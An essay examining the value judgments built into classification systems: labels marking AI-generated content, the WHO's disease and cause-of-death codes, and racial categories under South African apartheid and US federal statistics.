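# Value judgments in labels that separate human-made from AI-generated content

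## What the labels say and how they are attached

An AI label is a notice, shown with a text, picture, recording or video, that a generative model made or altered the work. Generative models are programs that produce new text, images or sound from patterns in their training data. Social media companies began to introduce these labels in 2023, and the European Union, China and California have since passed laws requiring disclosure. A smaller number of schemes label human work instead, with phrases such as "human authored".

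*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found that eight of the fourteen platforms with rules on disclosing AI content also gave creators a labelling tool. The wording of labels differs between platforms. Meta's platforms use "AI Info", and DeviantArt, a site for artists, uses "Created using AI tools". TikTok's creator label is for content "completely generated or significantly edited by AI".

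These labels all read as statements about provenance, the record of where content came from and how it was changed. But TikTok had to decide that significant editing calls for a label and slight editing does not, and someone has to decide which edits are significant. Those are value judgments, which concern what matters or which harm is worse rather than what happened.

### Four routes to a label

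A disclosure label, which people can see or hear, may be based on the maker's declaration, metadata, a watermark or a detection tool's estimate. Labels with the same wording can therefore be based on very different evidence.

The simplest method is to ask the maker. A person uploading a video ticks a box, and the platform shows a label based on the answer. Only the maker saw the whole process, so a declaration can cover things that leave no trace in the file, such as a model suggesting only the title. But this method relies on honesty, and Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues pointed out in their MIT policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023) that the people whose use of these tools does the most harm are unlikely to report themselves. Honest makers can also make mistakes, because they have to guess what the platform means by "significantly".

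Metadata is information about a file that travels with the file. The leading standard for it comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that follows the standard writes a manifest, a list of assertions about the file, and signs it cryptographically so later tampering invalidates the signature. Every manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. A platform can read the manifest and apply a label automatically. The manifest also provides a history of how the file was made and edited, which neither a watermark nor a detector supplies by itself.

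A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file or the manifest since the signing, but not that the picture is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report, stress that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer. On an ordinary computer, even a properly signed manifest can contain false assertions, because the owner controls every program. Plain text can rarely carry a manifest, because the standard needs a container such as a PDF or an Office document. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten popular generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and they commonly stripped those signals afterwards, so the next platform could not read them.

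A generator embeds a watermark in the content itself by making changes too small for people to notice, in the brightness of pixels or the choice of words. A matching decoder can later recover the model of origin, or an identifier that leads to a fuller record, but nothing about what a person did before or after generation. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) gives two examples. Meta's Stable Signature stays in an image however much an artist reworks it. Google's SynthID for text survives minor edits but becomes much harder to detect once somebody rewrites or translates the passage. The signal tends to be either present or absent, rather than weakening in proportion to the human share of the work. Attackers can also remove watermarks or forge them on human work, and some open models embed none.

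A detector is software that uses statistical patterns in a finished work to estimate the probability that AI produced it. It has no access to how the work was made. When the maker doesn't disclose this and the generator left no mark, a detector's estimate is the only remaining basis for a label. Young and colleagues write that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

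### Errors and thresholds

Any labelling method can produce false positives, where human work is labelled as AI-generated, and false negatives, where AI-generated work goes unlabelled or passes as human. Which error is more common depends partly on the threshold for applying a label, which may be a degree of AI use or a detector score. Lowering a detector's cut-off score catches more AI work but also flags more human work. When makers declare their own AI use, a help page describes the threshold.

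False negatives are common on the large platforms. Experts working with Rijsbosch and colleagues identified deepfakes (generated or manipulated media that falsely appear authentic) among posts on sensitive subjects such as elections and public health. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labeled only 33% of them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis that found both false positives and false negatives in an older scheme, TikTok's warning labels on COVID-19 videos. Of the videos that researchers checked by hand, 37.3% contained benign information but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none.

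Whether a label is wrong, though, depends on what "AI-generated" means, and better software cannot settle that. Suppose a photographer uses a generative tool to remove a lamp-post from a street scene, and the platform labels the picture "AI-generated". The label is a false positive if the term means that a model made the picture, but correct if it means that a model had any part in it.

### Process and impact

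Wittenberg and colleagues separate two aims that a label might serve. A process label describes how content was made, with or without generative AI, but not its consequences. An impact label warns that content could mislead, whatever tools its maker used. Content can be AI-generated without misleading anyone, as with digital art made from text prompts, or misleading without any AI, as with genuine footage cut by hand so that it appears to show something else.

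A label's aim affects the rest of its design. Wittenberg and colleagues argue that a process label needs neutral wording and should probably leave a post's ranking alone, since it will apply to much harmless and even useful work. An impact label is meant to reduce belief and sharing, so a negative tone and a lower ranking may suit it. Using one label for both purposes causes problems. Germani and Spitale object that people take "AI-generated" as a judgment of accuracy, although a model can produce a correct health leaflet and a person can invent a lie unaided. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, add the aim of giving users control, which requires a way to filter the content or opt out of it as well as a notice.

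### Where values enter

Sekwenz calls labelling a "socio-technical classification practice", meaning that people and machines together sort content into classes and that the sorting has effects. Values enter that sorting through four choices.

Whoever designs a label must choose which property to classify, which could be the use of AI, the power to mislead, the origin of the words, or the presence of a responsible human. They must also decide where to draw the line. A single video may have machine-made subtitles, a beauty filter, a corrected voice and a synthetic background, and Sekwenz argues that the useful question is whether the AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". That is a better question than whether AI was present, but someone still has to judge which changes are material.

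Labeling also involves choosing which kind of error to tolerate. Young and colleagues recommend that developers of public checking tools consider displaying only high-confidence results. This leaves more synthetic work unmarked but produces fewer misleading verdicts. An election regulator worried about a faked speech might accept more misleading verdicts in order to catch more synthetic work.

The last choice is what happens to content once it is labelled, which affects how much the other three choices matter. A mistaken label on a picture is only an irritation if nothing else happens, but it can cost the picture's maker income if the platform also hides the picture. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their reasons for restricting content. In the public database of those reports, Sekwenz found about 153 million statements under the heading "synthetic media" from September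 2023 to April 2026. Around 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label. The figures count statements, not separate posts, and do not prove that platforms acted because the content was synthetic. But they suggest that when platforms use a category for labelling, they usually also use it to restrict content.

### One article under three rules

Suppose a nurse in Porto dictates an article in Portuguese about her town's ambulance service. A model translates it into English and polishes the translation. The claims, examples and order of the argument are hers, but nearly every English word comes from the model.

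Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, classifies content by who produced it. Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text, images and translations created by an AI tool are "AI-generated", even after substantial edits, and publishers must declare them. Work that a person created and a tool then refined is "AI-assisted", and publishers need not declare it. Cader (2023) reported the distinction that September in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*, and it still stands. If the nurse put her article into a Kindle book, she would have to declare the English edition but not a Portuguese edition that the same model had polished. A man who took his subject, thesis and outline from a chatbot but wrote the sentences himself would not have to declare his book either, because the guidelines count borrowed ideas as assistance.

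A rule based on who had the ideas would reverse those results. The nurse's article would count as hers, and the man's as partly the model's. Germani and Spitale propose a similar but broader rule, under which the author is the person who conceives, directs and evaluates the work and accepts responsibility for it. They want to replace labels with a short statement of what the AI did and who checked the result. The nurse easily meets this standard for authorship if she reads English. If she does not, she cannot evaluate the wording published under her name, and her claim to the English text is weaker than her claim to the argument.

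Under the EU's AI Act, a publisher informing the public on a matter of public interest need not disclose AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the draft guidelines on the Act required the reviewer to examine the substance, so a spell-check would not be enough. The nurse's article could therefore run without a label in a newspaper whose editor had reviewed it properly, while the same text might need a label on a site that published it unread.

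The May 2026 draft guidelines listed translation among the substantive changes that require a machine-readable mark, a signal in the file that software can read and people normally cannot see. The final guidelines of July exempt translation, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A vendor's guide, Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*, notes that the publisher's separate duty can still apply to a translation that nobody has reviewed.

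Better detection would not settle the nurse's case, because a watermark in her English text would look the same if the model had written the whole article from a one-line prompt.

### The plain-fact objection

People who build labeling systems often reason that a label reporting a generative model's involvement contains no more judgment than "contains nuts" on a packet. Wittenberg and colleagues note that platforms may find it easier and less contentious to establish how a video was made than whether it is true, and that a public divided over fact-checkers may accept "neutral" process labels more readily. C2PA's guiding principles state that its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data are good or bad, only checks that the assertions are well formed, belong to the file and have not been tampered with.

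The objection is partly right. Once a definition is set, a work usually either meets it or doesn't, so a label can be factually wrong. A photorealistic image of a flood that never happened, made from a prompt, is AI-generated under any sensible definition.

But somebody has to choose which facts to record and which to display, and the facts alone don't settle that choice. Food packets carry nut warnings because nuts can kill some people. C2PA's own principles let makers assert whatever "they wish to disclose", make the maker's identity optional and allow people to remove sensitive details. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) leave captions, source code and standard editing outside the marking duty, although a model may have produced them. Nobody labels a report "Microsoft-Word-generated", to borrow an example from Germani and Spitale, even if the word processor suggested some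 of its phrases. In practice, the label means that a model was used in a way somebody thought worth mentioning. This reply doesn't affect the clear cases at either end, but Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of authentic and synthetic material, which would put most labels in the disputed middle.

### Fisher's case for labelling

In *Something AI Should Tell You*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Fisher argues that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, by which she means any media produced by generative AI. Her cumulative argument has an epistemic part, about forming true beliefs, and an expressive part, about giving human expression the recognition it deserves.

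The epistemic half rests on three claims. First, synthetic content is more often inaccurate than other content, because a generated image, unlike a photograph, isn't a record of light from a real scene. Second, it is more convincing when it is inaccurate. Photographs are realistic and broadly accurate, and drawings may be inaccurate but look it, whereas generated images can be both realistic and false. Third, its errors are of a different kind, so readers need different checks. A human bullshitter usually has a motive that an alert listener can spot, while a language model may invent a citation without any motive. Fisher concedes that the accuracy claim is weaker for text, where developers are under pressure to get things right. That claim is also the most likely to weaken as models improve, and she asks for the case to be revisited as they do.

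Fisher's expressive argument starts with art. If *Emma* turned out to have been written by a model, most readers would value it differently, because part of what they admire is Jane Austen's mind at work. Political speech gives a stronger reason. Free speech protects people partly because they are autonomous and can choose their own ends, so a crowd of bots demanding a new voting system has no such claim to be heard. Fisher also worries, more speculatively, that assertion depends on a general expectation of sincerity. If readers could no longer tell which sentences were sincere, that expectation might weaken and the practice of asserting things might collapse.

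Fisher argues that, in principle, only plausible content needs a label on epistemic grounds. This would include a fake picture of the former British prime minister Liz Truss in a lettuce suit, but not one of a lettuce with her face. Fisher doubts that platforms could apply that distinction, and would rather they labelled everything synthetic than nothing, even if this spoiled some jokes. She also exempts text that a person adopts as their own. She sees no argument for labelling a chatbot's paragraph that someone pastes into a post, because that person has made it part of their own expression. The nurse's article would seem to qualify for this exemption. A poem might not, because Fisher thinks that even grammar-correction software would probably lower the value of a poet's work, since poetry is an art of choosing words.

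Fisher's exemption for adopted text fits the expressive half of her argument better than the epistemic half. An invented citation is still false after someone pastes it under their own name, and a reader who knew it came from an AI would still know to check it. Fisher partly addresses this problem by observing that nobody could enforce a label on such text anyway. She also acknowledges that labeling would be expensive for smaller platforms and add friction for users, and that people may trust the labels more than their reliability deserves. In a footnote, she allows that platforms may eventually find it better to label human content instead.

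## Disease codes and the choices behind them

Before anyone can count causes of death, somebody has to decide what qualifies as a cause and which one to count when a patient had several, even though a cause of death seems more like a plain fact than "AI-generated" does. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases, injuries and causes of death. Governments use it for mortality statistics and insurers use it to settle claims, so its categories affect policy and money.

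### From Bertillon's list to the ICD

People counted causes of death long before they agreed on a list of them. A table that John Graunt published in 1662 lists 696 deaths in 1650 under "aged" and nine under grief. By the nineteenth century European states kept their own lists, and cholera made the differences between them a practical problem. Pilgrims who caught the disease at Mecca had once died on the slow journey home, but railways and steamships now brought them back to France alive and infectious.

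In 1891 the International Statistical Institute asked a committee led by Jacques Bertillon, the head of Paris's statistical office, to draw up a common list of causes of death. Bertillon based it on his office's own list, and the institute adopted it in 1893. The World Health Organization took over the list after the Second World War. The eleventh revision, ICD-11, came into effect on 1 January 2022, but countries switch slowly. The United States still codes deaths under ICD-10, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (2026).

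The list continued to reflect its origin. Bowker (1996), in *The History of Information Infrastructures*, reports that South African doctors noticed early on that it contained few tropical diseases. Later revisers often deliberately kept old choices. The conference that produced the 1938 edition gave up many improvements so that statistics would stay comparable and clerks could keep their working habits.

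### Bowker and Star's argument

The best-known study of the ICD is *Sorting Things Out* (1999) by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who worked through the archives in Geneva. They explain that an ideal classification would follow consistent principles, have no overlapping categories, and have a place for everything. They found no working system that met this ideal. The ICD groups some diseases by the part of the body affected, some by their origin, and some by the result of a test. Other entries, such as stillbirth and suicide, depend on ethical and political decisions. The first list had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on a census sheet.

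They argue in general that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They think this is unavoidable and not bad in itself. But they worry that once a choice is built into a form or a piece of software, the people who use it no longer see that anyone chose. Statistics can then become more precise while the moral question behind the categories remains unsettled. The book makes the same argument about nursing work, tuberculosis and apartheid's racial categories, and uses "torque" for the strain on a life that does not fit its category.

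### One death certificate

In routine mortality statistics, each death has a single underlying cause. WHO defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. The first event matters most because officials want to prevent deaths by breaking the chain.

On the standard death certificate, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line of Part 1 and the cause of each condition on the line below it. Part 2 is for other conditions that contributed. WHO's *ICD-11 MMS*, the reference guide for coders, includes an example with five entries. Pneumonia is on the top line, "hip fracture and heart failure" on the second, and "tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis" (a narrowing of the heart's arteries) on the third. Part 2 is empty.

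The coder first checks whether the first entry on the lowest line could have caused everything above it. Tripping on a carpet does not explain heart failure, so the coder goes on to the next rule and builds a chain from the top, beginning with pneumonia. The coder reads the second line from left to right and stops at the hip fracture, the first condition that could lead to pneumonia. On the third line, the first entry that could lead to a hip fracture is the trip. No lines remain, so the trip is the starting point, and the death counts as an accidental fall unless a later rule changes the result.

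If the doctor had put the heart conditions first on both lines, the coder would have arrived at heart disease instead, because coronary atherosclerosis can lead to heart failure, and heart failure can also lead to pneumonia. The patient and the diagnoses are the same, but the original order strengthens the case for spending money on preventing falls, while this one strengthens the case for spending it on heart disease.

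Later rules can also select a cause other than the one that started the chain. In another of the guide's examples, hardened arteries throughout the body led to coronary atherosclerosis, which led to a heart attack. Special instructions replace the general disease with the coronary disease, and then with the heart attack. The statistics therefore record the last event, although the underlying cause is defined as the first. WHO says the aim is to produce the statistics most useful for public health, so coders must follow the instructions "whether they might be considered medically correct or not". Similarly, a 1932 rule favoured cholera over leukaemia when either could equally be the underlying cause, because cholera was a matter of public health concern.

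A table that lists one cause per death counts the patient who tripped only as a fall. It omits the pneumonia, the heart failure and the diseased arteries, along with any doubt the doctor expressed, because coders following ICD-10's rules ignore words such as "apparently" and "possibly". WHO also wants countries to code every condition on the certificate, and researchers who use those fuller records can recover much of what the table leaves out.

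Coding cannot correct a doctor's mistakes. Scientific American's *Death by Flatulence and Other Shortcomings of Big Data* cites an investigation of 2,683 deaths among participants in the long-running American Framingham Heart Study. The investigation suggested that US statistics may overstate coronary heart disease by between 7.9% and 24.3%, and as much as twofold among older people.

### Residual categories

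A residual category, such as "other", holds whatever doesn't fit the named classes. Any list of diseases needs some, because doctors see rare and unclear conditions, and some patients die before anyone examines them. Bertillon estimated that his residual categories together covered more than half of the causes of death in Paris in 1900.

He and his successors spread them out instead. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the ICD but never as a top-level heading, so the uncertainty doesn't fall too heavily on any one disease. This also protected the list's reputation. At the first revision, American delegates wanted to drop the ill-defined entry "children's convulsions". The committee refused because the change would have increased the number of unknown causes and discredited the statistics.

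A residual category can be the most honest entry on a form because it lets a doctor who doesn't know the cause avoid guessing, but it is also convenient for a doctor in a hurry. Researchers call entries too vague or implausible to serve as an underlying cause "garbage codes". *Determining causes of death*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, puts their share at 2% to 52% of deaths in 2014, depending on the country. The institute discards sources with more than 50% and uses statistical models to reassign the rest to probable causes, for example by dividing deaths from unspecified road accidents among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The finished table has fewer gaps, but some of its detail comes from a model rather than from anyone who knew how the person died.

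### Live births and stillbirths

Infant mortality is the number of babies who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 live births. The rate therefore depends on which babies count as born alive, which officials have long disagreed about. In the 1920s Maryland's definition covered "all products of conception", while the state of Washington included only those past the seventh month of pregnancy. An international compromise in 1930 required three attempts to breathe before a death counted as an infant's rather than a stillbirth.

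*The ICD as Information Infrastructure*, a chapter of Bowker and Star's book, opens with a 1927 complaint that a proposed new definition of stillbirth was "unscientific". But science alone could not have settled the question, because even if a midwife counts a baby's breaths, someone has to decide how many are enough for a live birth.

The definition of a live birth can greatly change a country's infant mortality rate. Suppose a country has 100,000 undisputed live births, and 400 of those babies die within a year. Another 100 babies, born extremely early, gasp for a few minutes and die. If the country records those 100 as stillbirths, its infant mortality rate is 4.0 per 1,000 live births. If it records them as live births, the rate is 5.0, although the babies' care was the same. Under WHO's modern definition, a baby who shows any sign of life after delivery is a live birth, however short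 the pregnancy. The Soviet Union left out babies born before 28 weeks, or below a certain weight or length, if they died within seven days, so its rate was lower than it would have been under WHO's rule.

### Three disputed entries

Homosexuality entered the ICD in 1948, in the sixth revision, as a form of "sexual deviation". The American Psychiatric Association's board voted in December 1973 to remove it from the association's own manual, the DSM, after what Bowker and Star call "direct and vigorous lobbying" by gay and lesbian advocates. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer made the medical argument that a mental disorder should regularly cause distress or impair a person's social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself did neither. Opponents forced a vote of the whole membership in 1974, and 58% supported the board. WHO removed it in ICD-10, which its member states approved in May 1990.

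Critics complained that psychiatrists had settled a scientific question by vote. They were partly right, but the old entry on homosexuality also rested on a value judgment, because it treated an unusual desire as a defect in itself. Evidence against the entry had also been building since 1957, when the psychologist Evelyn Hooker showed that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their personality tests.

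ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. ICD-11, which member states adopted in May 2019, replaced it with gender incongruence, a lasting mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex, and put the entry in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. WHO said that the evidence no longer supported calling it a mental disorder and that doing so caused stigma. Researchers who interviewed 250 transgender people in Mexico City for the revision found that rejection and violence predicted distress better than the incongruence did. WHO kept a code because many health systems will not pay for treatment without one. Some transgender advocates objected to a separate entry for children, who don't need medical treatment before puberty.

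The dispute over "old age" began when WHO chose the term for ICD-11 to replace the ICD-10 entry "senility", which had come to sound insulting and which doctors seldom used. The new entry was in a chapter for symptoms and signs, and a separate code described "ageing-related" conditions as the result of "pathological processes". Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022) describe the protest, in which they took part, in *How "old age" was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*. They accept that WHO never meant to call ageing a disease, but they feared that doctors would record "old age" because of a patient's age alone and stop looking for something they could treat. PAHO's *Old age and the new ICD-11*, a statement by Latin American specialists, adds that old age is not a health problem for many people.

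Campaigners, including a Brazilian movement called Old Age Is Not a Disease, took their case to WHO, and three of them met its ICD-11 committee in October 2021. WHO then replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", meaning a decline in the physical and mental capacities a person can draw on. It also changed "pathological" to "biological" in the other code. *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*, from the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, reports that the researcher David Sinclair and four others published a rebuttal arguing that the original code had never treated a person's age in years as a disease, and that the ICD should represent advanced pathological ageing.

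### The looping effect

The ICD's code for a heart attack doesn't affect how an artery behaves. Psychiatric categories are less predictable because patients can learn about them. People change in response to being classified, and those changes then alter the class, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect.

Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists revived this rare diagnosis, and some of their cases became famous. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within about a decade the average was seventeen. Therapists had learned to draw out more personalities, unhappy people had learned what the condition looked like, and the new cases then became part of the standard description. Hacking thought that the patients' distress was real and that the diagnosis had helped shape it. He did not accuse them of pretending.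 If he was right, the number of cases did not rise only because doctors were finding patients whom earlier doctors had missed.

Sometimes the recorded diagnosis changes even though the patient's condition hasn't. Bowker and Star describe an academic who discussed with her psychoanalyst each year how to fill in her insurance form. They needed a diagnosis that was serious enough for the insurer but would do her no harm if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive because they thought nobody would hold it against an academic.

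### When a value-laden classification is the better one

Bowker and Star argue that every classification favours some point of view. This does not imply that the ICD is politics in medical language. If they are right, finding values in one classification cannot show that it is worse than its rivals. The same applies to AI labels.

A classification can also reflect values and still be accurate. The philosopher John Dupré pointed out in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that botanists put garlic in the lily family, while cooks would never group the two. Both ways of grouping depend on real properties of the plants, and which is better depends on whether someone is studying descent or cooking.

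A value judgment can sometimes make data more accurate. Bowker reports that in 1927 the Dutch state allowed doctors to give families a discreet diagnosis and send the real one to the statistical service anonymously. Recorded deaths from syphilis, suicide, cancer and diabetes rose considerably in Amsterdam, while those from benign tumours fell. The reform, which spared families' feelings, almost certainly made the figures more accurate.

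A better classification, then, serves a defensible purpose, draws the distinctions that purpose requires, and gives the same answer when the facts are the same. The underlying-cause rule usually gives the same answer when two coders read the same certificate, but it can give different ones when two doctors list the same conditions in a different order.

The categories also need checking against evidence from outside the system. Bowker and Star describe how institutions can come to observe and treat only what their categories name, until the categories seem obviously true. Autopsies are one such check on death certificates, and their findings often differ from the recorded cause.

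It should also be possible to correct mistakes. Bowker and Star want classifications to keep traces of how people made them, and they conclude that "the only good classification is a living classification." But each revision makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones. WHO therefore accepts proposed corrections online but tells countries not to fix apparent errors on their own. A small community can allow more freedom. Bullard (2017), in *Classification Design*, studied volunteers who maintain the tags on an archive of fan works and found that their departures from standard methods fitted the needs and values of the archive's users.

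By these tests, removing homosexuality improved the ICD as well as making it more acceptable, because the entry had little evidence behind it and harmed the people it described. The new wording for old age is harder to judge. It directs attention to what a patient can still do, which may help a doctor plan treatment. But a statistician reading a death certificate may learn little more from "decline in intrinsic capacity" than from "senility".

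## Racial categories in South Africa and the United States

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 classified people by race, whereas disease codes classify conditions that people have. The Act was a foundation of apartheid, under which a white minority government separated the country's residents by race. The Group Areas Act of the same year reserved neighbourhoods for single races, and other laws banned marriage and sex between white people and everyone else. To enforce these laws, officials first had to decide each person's race.

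### How the Act defined race

Under South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950), a white person was someone "who in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as" white. A "native", the Act's word for a Black African, was a member of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa" or someone generally accepted as one. A coloured person was anyone who was neither white nor native. South Africans used "coloured" mainly for people of mixed descent, but the Act's definition also included Indian and Chinese South Africans.

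When looks and reputation conflicted, the 1950 law went by reputation. Someone who obviously looked white did not count as white if people generally accepted them as coloured, and someone who did not look white could count as white if people generally accepted them as such. Parliament changed this in 1962. Under the new wording, which *Apartheid Era Laws* reproduces, a person who was "obviously Non-White" could no longer qualify through acceptance. A 1967 amendment made descent decisive in many cases, because a child of two parents classified as white also counted as white.

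The groups also varied from one law to another. *Mind Your Colour* lists the definitions. The Immorality Act of 1927, which banned sex across the colour line, divided people into Europeans and natives but did not define "European". Its 1950 amendment divided them into Europeans and non-Europeans.

In 1959 the South African government split the coloured group into seven, including "Other Asiatic" and "Other Coloured". A woman classified as Indian objected that she was Cape Malay, and in 1967 a Cape court declared the whole list of subgroups void for vagueness. The court ordered officials to record her simply as coloured.

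### Officials, boards and judges

The Director of Census made the first classification, using forms from the 1951 census and any other records he had. He could change it whenever he thought it was wrong, after giving the person notice and a hearing. The result went on an identity card, which police could demand to see, and on a list that anyone could read at the local magistrate's office.

Anyone could object to their own classification or to somebody else's. People who challenged another person's race had to swear an affidavit and deposit ten pounds, which they lost if the challenge failed. A board of at least three people, chaired by a judge or magistrate, heard the case. Only the person whose race was in dispute could then appeal to the Supreme Court on the classification itself. Objections initially had no time limit, but *Population Registration Act, 1950*, an encyclopedia article on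 the law, reports that a 1956 amendment gave people 30 days to contest their own classification.

The burden of proof depended on appearance. The *Population Registration Act, 1950*, as amended to 1973, presumed that a person who obviously looked white was white until somebody proved otherwise. Others had to show that people accepted them as white, and the Act tied acceptance to where a person lived, worked and mixed socially. The original 1950 Act did not explain how to judge appearance. Amendments in the 1960s told officials to consider a person's habits, education, speech and demeanour too, but officials also improvised their own tests. In the best-known test, an official pushed a pencil into a person's hair and watched how easily it came out.

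Judges applying the original wording had no better method. *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White*, a newspaper report from 1961, describes a family who appealed after a board classified them as coloured. The six children filed past Mr Justice Snyman, who asked, "What is a white person? How can I judge?" He decided that the father had the features of a Mediterranean European and ruled that the family was white, although the evidence cast doubt on the father's descent.

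The rules could also change during a case. In an appeal judgment, Jansen (1972) considered a man whom officials had classified as Chinese but who wanted to be classified as white. The officials had used the original definition, but the board that heard his objection applied the 1962 definition, which Parliament had made retrospective.

### Sandra Laing's three reclassifications

Sandra Laing was born in 1955 in the small town of Piet Retief to Afrikaner parents and, like them, was officially classified as white. She had darker skin and curlier hair than her brothers, but her family treated her as white and took her to their church.

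In 1966, when she was ten, parents of other pupils at her white boarding school complained about her looks. The school expelled her, two police officers took her home, and officials reclassified her as coloured.

Her father, Abraham Laing, fought the decision. Although the state had changed the entry, the family had to find the evidence to change it back. He could document the family's white ancestry, and he took blood tests to support his claim to be her father. Blood tests at the time could rule a man out but could not prove paternity, and his did not rule him out. But all this was evidence of descent, and the definition then in force depended mainly on appearance and acceptance. Under the 1962 wording, ten years of acceptance by a white family and church could not help a child whom officials thought obviously non-white.

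After hearings at the Ministry of the Interior failed, the Laings went to the Supreme Court in Pretoria. Judge Galgut confirmed in 1967 that Sandra was coloured, according to Film Education's *Issues to do with the Supreme Court Scene in SKIN*, a teaching guide to a film about her life. Parliament then passed the amendment on descent, and officials reclassified her as white when she was eleven, although neither her looks nor her parentage had changed.

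The amendment did not end the uncertainty for everyone. In the debate on the bill, recorded in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1967), the opposition member L. G. Murray complained that most people's classification would not be final as long as an official could change it at any time. He added that he did not want to help coloured people cross into the white group.

Being classified as white again did not restore Laing's old life. Bowker and Star quote a 1968 magazine report that for most of the two years after her expulsion she got up in time for school, put on her uniform and sat around the house. White people shunned her, and she eventually went to a boarding school for coloured children.

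At fifteen she ran away to Swaziland with Petrus Zwane, a Black man, and later spent three months in jail for crossing the border illegally. Her father threatened to kill her, and they never met again. Apartheid law barred her, as a white woman, from living with Zwane or raising their two children, whom officials had classified as coloured. To avoid losing the children, she asked to be reclassified as coloured. Her father had earlier refused his permission, but she obtained the change at 26. Kirkus Reviews' *When She Was White*, a review of Judith Stone's biography of her, counts this as the third change of her official race.

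### Torque

In their chapter on apartheid, Bowker and Star use Laing's case to explain torque, a term from mechanics for a twisting force. They use it for cases where a person's life follows one course and their official category follows another. People hardly notice their category while their family, school, neighbours and papers all place them in the same one. When these conflict for years, they pull the person in different directions.

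None of Laing's classifications fitted her whole life. As a coloured child, she lost her school and any secure right to live with her parents in a white area. As a white teenager, she still could not find a white school that would take her, and her relationship with Zwane was a crime. Being reclassified as coloured again protected her claim to her children but confirmed her separation from the family she grew up in.

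Torque can occur without error. Officials could defend each of the three decisions about Laing under the law of the day, so applying the rules more carefully would not have spared her. Bowker and Star attribute part of the torque to two methods of classification being used at once. One applies a strict criterion, such as having two parents with white identity cards. The other compares a person with a typical member of the group. Laing was white by the first method and coloured by the second, and changes in the law altered which method counted.

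### The American categories

The United States has recorded race in every census since 1790, and until the middle of the twentieth century census-takers usually decided each person's race themselves. The modern categories date from 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains that the directive is meant to make data on race and ethnicity comparable across federal agencies. The agencies needed this data partly to enforce the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

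The 1977 directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. It treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity, and warned that none of the categories was scientific. People of mixed origin had to be placed in the single category that best reflected how their community recognised them. This resembles "general acceptance" in the South African Act, but the US classification did not determine where anyone could live.

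In 1997 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed people to choose more than one race and said it preferred their own answers to an observer's. It also put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories. It rejected a single "multiracial" box, which would have grouped someone with Black and white parents with someone with Asian and American Indian parents.

Agencies still needed a rule for counting mixed answers. In 2000 OMB told agencies enforcing civil rights law to count a person who chose white and one minority race under the minority race. The rule makes sense for that purpose, because an employer who discriminates against Black workers would probably also discriminate against one with a white mother, but it would be a poor way to describe how people see themselves.

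The number of mixed answers also depends on how officials process them. The number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to changes in the population.

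### The 2024 revision and its status

In March 2024, a new standard replaced the 1997 one (OMB, 2024). It merged the two questions into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with "Hispanic or Latino" as one of the answers. It also added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category, so agencies no longer had to count people from those groups as white.

Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains that the main reason for the combined question was that many Latinos had been choosing the residual category "Some other race" on the race question, which made the data too imprecise to be much use against discrimination. Some researchers feared that a combined question would blur the difference between race and ethnicity and undercount Afro-Latinos. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's conservative policy agenda, raised the concern that the new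 data could favour progressive political aims.

The 2024 standard is still officially in force, but much of the government has not adopted it. OMB (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time to comply, until September 2029. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials might abandon the new categories. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026, the Census Bureau stopped preparing to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey.

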